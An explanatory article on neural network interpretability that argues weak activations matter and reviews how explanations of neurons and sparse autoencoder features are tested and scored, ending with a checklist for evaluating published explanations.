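*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that calling something "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security, because most of the time it activates, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This objection is based on how often the feature activates, without weighting each activation by its effect on the network. Showing that the name also misrepresents the feature's influence would require comparing its total effect on the network for text about the bridge with its total effect for other text.

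Activations are also hard to compare across features, because a unit of activation changes the output more for some features than for others. If each unit changes the output by 8 for one feature and by 0.1 for another, an activation of 0.5 in the first changes the output by 4, while an activation of 10 in the second changes it by only 1. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard sparse autoencoders are trained only on activation values and not on their effects, which biases the autoencoders towards neglecting features with small activations that strongly influence the output. Ignoring activations below the same threshold for every feature could therefore remove some of the most important features.

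### Masking part of the range in ResNet18

Top Impact groups whole images, but La Rosa and colleagues tested activation ranges more directly in 2023. They used the ResNet18 layer and the five clusters from their work on Clustered Compositional Explanations. They masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. For comparison, they also masked the top 0.5% of activations, the range that earlier labelling methods explain.

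If the network doesn't use a range of activations, masking that range should never change a prediction. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* adds that if the network relies only on the highest activations, masking them should have a clearly larger effect than masking lower ones.

The published results give only the percentage of changed predictions. The two right-hand columns below are estimates of what each cluster would contain if positive activations followed an exponential distribution.

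| Range masked | Predictions changed | Estimated share of positive activations | Estimated share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 (lowest) | 9.7% | 45% | 12% |
| Cluster 2 | 12.9% | 29% | 27% |
| Cluster 3 | 12.3% | 16% | 29% |
| Cluster 4 | 11.6% | 7% | 22% |
| Cluster 5 (highest) | 13.8% | 2% | 9% |
| Top 0.5% of all activations | 12.9% | – | – |

Activations in the lower and middle ranges affect the predictions. Masking any of clusters 2 to 4 changed almost as many predictions as masking the highest activations. Cluster 5 includes the top 0.5% of activations, so the separate result for the top 0.5% adds little.

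But these ranges contain very different numbers of activations. On the exponential estimate, the lowest cluster contains more than 20 times as many as the highest, yet changes fewer predictions. An activation in the highest cluster therefore has, on average, more than 30 times the effect of one in the lowest. This supports both Bricken and colleagues' view of individual activations and Oikarinen and Weng's finding about the total effect.

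The 9.7% figure for the lowest cluster is harder to interpret because almost all of these clusters received only default labels. The small values may contain information that the labels miss. But setting nearly half of all positive activations to zero also lowers the layer's overall output, which alone could change some predictions.

Replacing each value in the cluster with the cluster's average would help distinguish these explanations, because it would remove only the differences between small values and keep the overall output about the same. If about 10% of predictions still changed, those differences would matter. If hardly any changed, the network would need only a roughly constant amount of weak activation.

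### Masking a concept's range in language models

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a similar test on language models, with a different range for each concept. The researchers recorded a neuron's activations on all training texts about a concept, such as sports news, and calculated their mean μ and standard deviation σ. They then set the neuron to zero only when its activation lay between

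μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ

If the activations follow a normal distribution, this range includes about 99% of them. For comparison, the researchers set the same neurons to zero on every input. They selected the neurons in the second-to-last layer with the highest activations for the concept, taking the top 50% in BERT and GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B.

A successful intervention makes the model fail on the target concept without harming the others. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

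| Model and dataset | Target, whole neurons | Target, range only | Other concepts, whole neurons | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87 | −85 | −16 | −6 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −74 | −74 | −10 | −4 |
| GPT-2, 14 article categories | −81 | −78 | −15 | −2 |
| Llama, news topics | −93 | −94 | −66 | −48 |
| Llama, emotions | −80 | −80 | −70 | −59 |
| Llama, 14 article categories | −99 | −99 | −91 | −66 |

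Masking only the range suppressed the target concept about as well as masking whole neurons, and it generally did less harm to other concepts. The activations outside the range therefore help the model with those concepts. Range masking had little advantage in BERT, because even masking whole neurons did not reduce accuracy on the other concepts. For GPT-2 on news topics, range masking lowered the model's confidence in the other concepts by 22 points, compared with 16 for masking whole neurons.

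Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well, was 7.0 before any intervention. Masking whole neurons raised it to between 11.6 and 12.8, while masking ranges raised it to only about 8. Replacing whole neurons with their means raised it by 7.4 to 8.8 points, more than replacing them with zero did, so the mean is not always the less disruptive replacement.

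These results support the idea that one neuron can serve different purposes at different activation levels, but they don't isolate small activations. The range for a concept lies around that concept's average activation, so the activations left in place include both smaller and larger ones. Range masking also changes fewer activations, which would reduce the side effects even if the levels had no special meaning. Masking an equal number of randomly chosen activations would be a useful control.

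The width of the ranges may explain why Llama still lost so much accuracy on other concepts. Suppose two concepts have normally distributed activations with the same spread. If their averages are one standard deviation apart, the range for one includes 93% of the activations for the other. If they are four standard deviations apart, it includes only 7%. Masking a range can separate two concepts only if the neuron's activations for them are far apart.

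## Writing and scoring explanations that cover the whole range

Because weak activations affect a network's output, a good explanation of a unit should predict both weak and strong activations. Researchers test an explanation by giving it to a person or a model, asking for predictions of the unit's activations on new inputs, and comparing these with the real activations. How well this tests predictions of weak activations depends on which inputs are included.

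### People as predictors

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues asked ten people to predict activations in InceptionV1. For each unit, participants saw nine reference images that activated it most and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the reference images were generated by optimisation and 92% when they were photographs. Without reference images, people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

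In a second experiment, some participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, as readers of a published visualisation often do. Accuracy fell to about 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph.

The researchers made the task as easy as they could by pairing each photograph from the top of the unit's range with one from the bottom. They caution that the results may not hold for less extreme activations.

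*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can predict how covering part of an image affects a unit's activation. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose which copy activated the unit more strongly. If x* shows what causes the activation, it should help people notice when the cause is missing.

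Optimised images raised accuracy by only seven or eight percentage points over what people could guess from the covered photographs alone. Crowdworkers were right 68% of the time with optimised images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored 69% with optimised images, 73% with photographs and 62% with none.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the easy task on nine image networks, and people who saw photographs as references were right about 80% of the time. For two versions of ResNet-50, they then tested lower activations by taking the test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. The reference images still came from the extremes.

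Accuracy with optimised images was already close to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers did not test these images at lower percentiles. With photographs as references, accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at lower percentiles. Units that were easy to predict at the top of the activation range were not necessarily easy to predict lower down.

These percentiles cover much of the activation range. If a unit's activations followed an exponential distribution over a million images, the 99th percentile would lie at about a third of the maximum, the 95th at a fifth and the 85th at a seventh. But the less active photograph in each pair also became less extreme, so the two photographs differed less in activation, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

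The test might be unfair if the unit responds to something else at lower activations. The researchers considered this but thought it unlikely because the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. However, activations with this shape can still have more than one cause. The two-cue unit, for example, responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs. Its activations peak at zero and become rarer as they increase, yet dogs cause nearly all the weak ones.

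### Simulating activations with a model

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Most researchers therefore use a language model to make the predictions. Zhang and Wang describe the method that OpenAI introduced in 2023 for neurons in language models:

1. Set negative activations to zero, scale the rest so that the maximum is 10, and convert them to whole numbers.
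2. Show a language model, the explainer, some texts with these numbers and ask it what activates the neuron.
3. Give only the explanation to a simulator, which predicts the activation of each token in new texts. OpenAI used the same model, GPT-4, as both explainer and simulator.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

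The first step hides many weak activations from the explainer. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns every activation below 5% of the maximum into zero. If positive activations follow an exponential distribution and the maximum is 12 times their mean, 45% of them become zero. Rounding down would turn 70% of them into zero.

The choice of test inputs matters even more. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers usually mix top-activating examples with random ones, because running simulation on hundreds of examples per feature takes too much compute. Such a test can completely miss the middle of the activation range.

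Suppose that the explanation of the two-cue unit is "responds to snow", and that the simulator judges the amount of snow perfectly but ignores everything else. The test set consists of the top ten images, all of snow, and ten random ones. About 60% of such test sets contain no dogs, and the explanation then gets a perfect score. Even if one of the random images shows a dog with an activation of 1.5, the correlation is 0.998. Other test sets give very different results:

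| Test images | Correlation for "responds to snow" |
|---|---|
| Top ten and ten random images, including one dog | 0.998 |
| Equal numbers from ten equal-width bins | 0.98 |
| All images | 0.43 |
| All images with activations between 0 and 3 | 0.04 |

Even when a researcher samples the whole range, a single correlation can miss errors in part of it. Examples of snow fill seven of the ten equal-width bins, so the errors on dogs hardly lower the score. A separate score for each part of the range would reveal them.

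Small test sets are still common. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports simulation scores for features of vision models, based on ten held-out images per feature. For one type of sparse autoencoder, the average correlations on three datasets were between 0.20 and 0.35. With so few images, as the paper notes, a real but modest correlation can easily fail to reach statistical significance. By contrast, *DUNE* (2026) describes a version of simulation scoring that uses a single concept to predict a unit's activation on all the test images.

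Test sets can also let a simulator score well without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines shortcuts such as the position of the active token. If every text is centred on that token, a simulator can score well by always predicting a peak in the middle. A useful control is to give the simulator another unit's explanation and see how far the score drops.

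### Predicting whether a feature is active

Paulo and colleagues propose simpler tests for sparse autoencoder features. In *detection*, a model reads the explanation and decides whether a whole text activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, the model sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. With Llama 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 features costs about $600 to $700 with either test, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. This makes it affordable to include examples from the whole range of activations.

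Neither test measures whether an explanation predicts how strong an activation is. Paulo and colleagues argue that this matters less for features that are rarely active, because most of the variance could come from whether the feature is active at all. But if positive activations follow an exponential distribution, perfectly predicting whether the feature is active explains only about half of the variance. Researchers also need a task such as Zhang and Wang's ranking task to test whether an explanation separates weak activations from strong ones.

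### Linear Explanations

A phrase such as "responds to snow" doesn't indicate how strongly the unit responds to anything else. Having found that a neuron's top images account for only a small share of its effect on the network, Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation for an image x is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

where P(c|x) is the probability that the image contains concept c. They choose the concepts as follows:

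1. Estimate the probability of every candidate concept in every image. One version of the method uses the dataset's labels. The other uses SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and includes about 6,800 English nouns among its candidates.
2. Fit a weighted sum of all the concepts to the neuron's activations on 70% of the images. A penalty on large weights sets many of them to zero.
3. Build a shorter list one concept at a time. At each step, try the ten available concepts with the highest weights and keep the one that improves the predictions most. Stop at ten concepts, or earlier if another would hardly help.
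4. Fit the weights of the chosen concepts again without the penalty.

Unlike a method based on top images, this procedure would choose dogs first when explaining the two-cue unit. Leaving out dogs adds about 0.15 to the average squared error, while leaving out snow adds only about 0.03, because dogs are so much more common. In ResNet-50, the method found both roles of neuron 136, which responds to skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, while the methods based on top images described only the snow.

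The formula uses the probability that a concept is present and ignores how much of it the image contains. It can predict that dogs activate a unit less than snow does, but it can predict that a small dog in the background activates the unit less than a large one only if SigLIP is less sure about the small dog. For the two-cue unit, the best explanation based only on whether snow and dogs are present would have a correlation of 0.86 over all images.

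To score the explanations, Oikarinen and Weng used a second SigLIP model as the simulator, because an explainer and a simulator that are the same model could share a misunderstanding. They tested each explanation on the 20% of images that they had set aside, which for ImageNet is 10,000 images. The average correlations were:

| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations (labels) | Linear Explanations (SigLIP) |
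|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (scenes) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 | – | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Linear Explanations did best on every network but still left most of the variation unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variance.

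Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. They scored the change on a scale where replacing every activation with the neuron's mean gives 0 and a perfect simulation gives 1. For ResNet-50, the SigLIP version scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so even the best explanations were only slightly better substitutes for the neuron than its mean activation.

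### A comparison judged by people

A model that scores explanations can still make mistakes that a person would not. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to judge explanations. Their study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also known as *Beyond Top Activations*), cost only $720 because it used importance sampling.

The researchers compared five methods on 100 random neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each neuron and explanation, they showed people 90 images, 15 at a time, and asked them to select the ones that contained the concept. Two people judged each image. The score was the estimated correlation between the presence of the concept and the neuron's activation over the whole dataset, not just over the top images.

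People's mistakes matter a lot when a concept is rare. In a trial run, about 13% of the answers were wrong. At that error rate, if a concept appears in 1% of images and two people both report it in an image, the chance that it is there is only 31%. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to turn the answers into probabilities instead of taking a majority vote. They did this once with the same starting probability for every image and once with starting probabilities from SigLIP.

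The table shows the results with the same starting probability for every image. The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.02.

| Method | How it produces an explanation | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | Fits a concept to all activations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches concepts to top images | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language model describes top images | 0.158 | 0.067 |
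| MAIA | Language-model agent examines images and edits them | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| INVERT, one concept | Searches the dataset's labels | 0.126 | 0.077 |

Linear Explanations scored highest for both networks. Across both ways of combining the answers, it averaged 0.195, ahead of CLIP-Dissect at 0.160. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is probably because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations. They suggest that the methods based on large language models did worse partly because those methods focused on top images and gave descriptions too specific for lower activations.

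The reason is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the methods also choose from different concepts and use different models. A more direct test would be to fit Linear Explanations once to all activations and once to only the highest ones. On ResNet-50, the lead over Describe-and-Dissect is also small compared with the standard errors.

An automated comparison in the same study suggests that covering the whole range is not enough for a high score. Clustered Compositional Explanations, which use 15 concepts in total to describe five activation ranges, scored 0.15 on ResNet-50, while Linear Explanations scored 0.24 with a single concept. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the lower score mainly to the method's fixed list of labels, which lacks the animal species that neurons in later layers respond to.

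### What to show the explainer

Paulo and colleagues tested whether the examples given to an explainer affect how well its explanations work at low activations. They showed the explainer 40 texts that activated a feature, using the top examples, a random sample, or a sample from all ten deciles of the feature's activations. They then tested each explanation on 100 activating texts, ten from each decile, and 100 that did not activate the feature.

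Explanations from top examples were more specific and better at ruling out inactive texts, but they recognised fewer of the activating ones. All the explanations were less accurate for lower deciles, especially those from top examples. Random samples and samples from all deciles gave similar results, and both were better on average than top examples. Their main weakness was that they sometimes led to explanations too broad to be useful.

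A mixture of examples may avoid both problems. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer sees up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. The test covers the same quartiles but uses different articles. It also includes texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being explained, because a vague explanation is more likely to get these wrong than random texts.

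In *From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026), Gu, Beattie and colleagues tested other kinds of evidence about sparse autoencoder features from two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about a feature and asked it which of two similar images activated the feature more. The evidence included low-activating images and reconstructions of an image with the feature turned down or up.

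To make a reconstruction, the researchers multiply the feature's activation z by a factor γ. If h is the model's representation of a patch of the image and d is the feature's decoder direction, the new representation is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)z d

A second network then turns the changed representations back into an image. A γ of 0 removes the feature, and a γ above 1 strengthens it. Strengthening one feature, whose top images showed birds with pale tails, made the tail feathers whiter without changing the bird's pose.

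| Evidence given to the model | Average accuracy over eight tests |
|---|---|
| Text description | 63.6% |
| Top images | 66.8% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 67.5% |
| Top images and low-activating images | 71.7% |
| All three kinds of image | 72.7% |

Low-activating images helped most, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points over top images alone. Reconstructions then added about one more point on average. They improved seven of the eight results but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet with DINOv3.

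This doesn't prove that the model could predict small activations. The two images in each pair had very different activations, and the low-activating images helped mainly by showing what the feature does not respond to. Adding examples from the middle of the range would be useful. Reconstructions with γ between 0 and 1 could also show directly what a weaker version of a feature looks like. But for individual patch features, the measured response changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time, so researchers would need to measure the feature again after each change.

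### How much scores depend on the pipeline

Scores from different studies may not be comparable even when the studies use the same type of test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored sparse autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. For comparison, they also varied the design of the autoencoder.

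They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC near 1 means each feature keeps about the same score when the procedure changes. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
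| Text corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that writes explanations | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of explanations | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

In simulation scoring on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The design accounted for at most 11% in any test. Average scores were fairly stable across draws, but with simulation or detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with those in another only about as much as expected by chance.

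The low values for the corpus partly reflect real differences, because a feature may have a clear meaning in computer code but not in ordinary prose. The ICC can also be low when all the features have similar true scores, even if the noise is modest. Even so, a high score from a single draw is not trustworthy. The study used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

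The results also make it harder to choose a test. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared to 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But in the newer study, just rephrasing an explanation changed fuzzing scores a lot.

The draw could matter so much partly because some samples contain more weak activations than others. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could do so by fixing the number of examples from each quantile and checking whether the scores become more stable.

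Even a reliable low score can have several causes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that a feature may respond to texts with nothing in common, or the explainer may have missed a pattern. Their software compares explanations from three models and scores from three tests, then suggests features for a person to inspect. This helps determine whether a description of a unit's weak activations is bad or no simple description exists.

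### A checklist for published explanations

- Look up which examples the explainer saw. If they all came from the top, the explanation is only a guess about the rest of the range.
- Look for a separate score for weak activations, with the cut-off stated and at least 50 weakly activating inputs.
- Compare the score with a baseline, such as an explanation taken from another unit or, for ablation, the unit's mean activation.
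- Check that the inactive test inputs include some that resemble the active ones. Random inputs are too easy to rule out.
- Check that different models wrote and scored the explanation, and that a person read some of the weakly activating inputs.
- Ask whether the score stayed similar with a second random draw, and preferably with a second dataset.
- If the explanation is supposed to describe the unit's role in the network, look for a test in which predicted activations replace the real ones.
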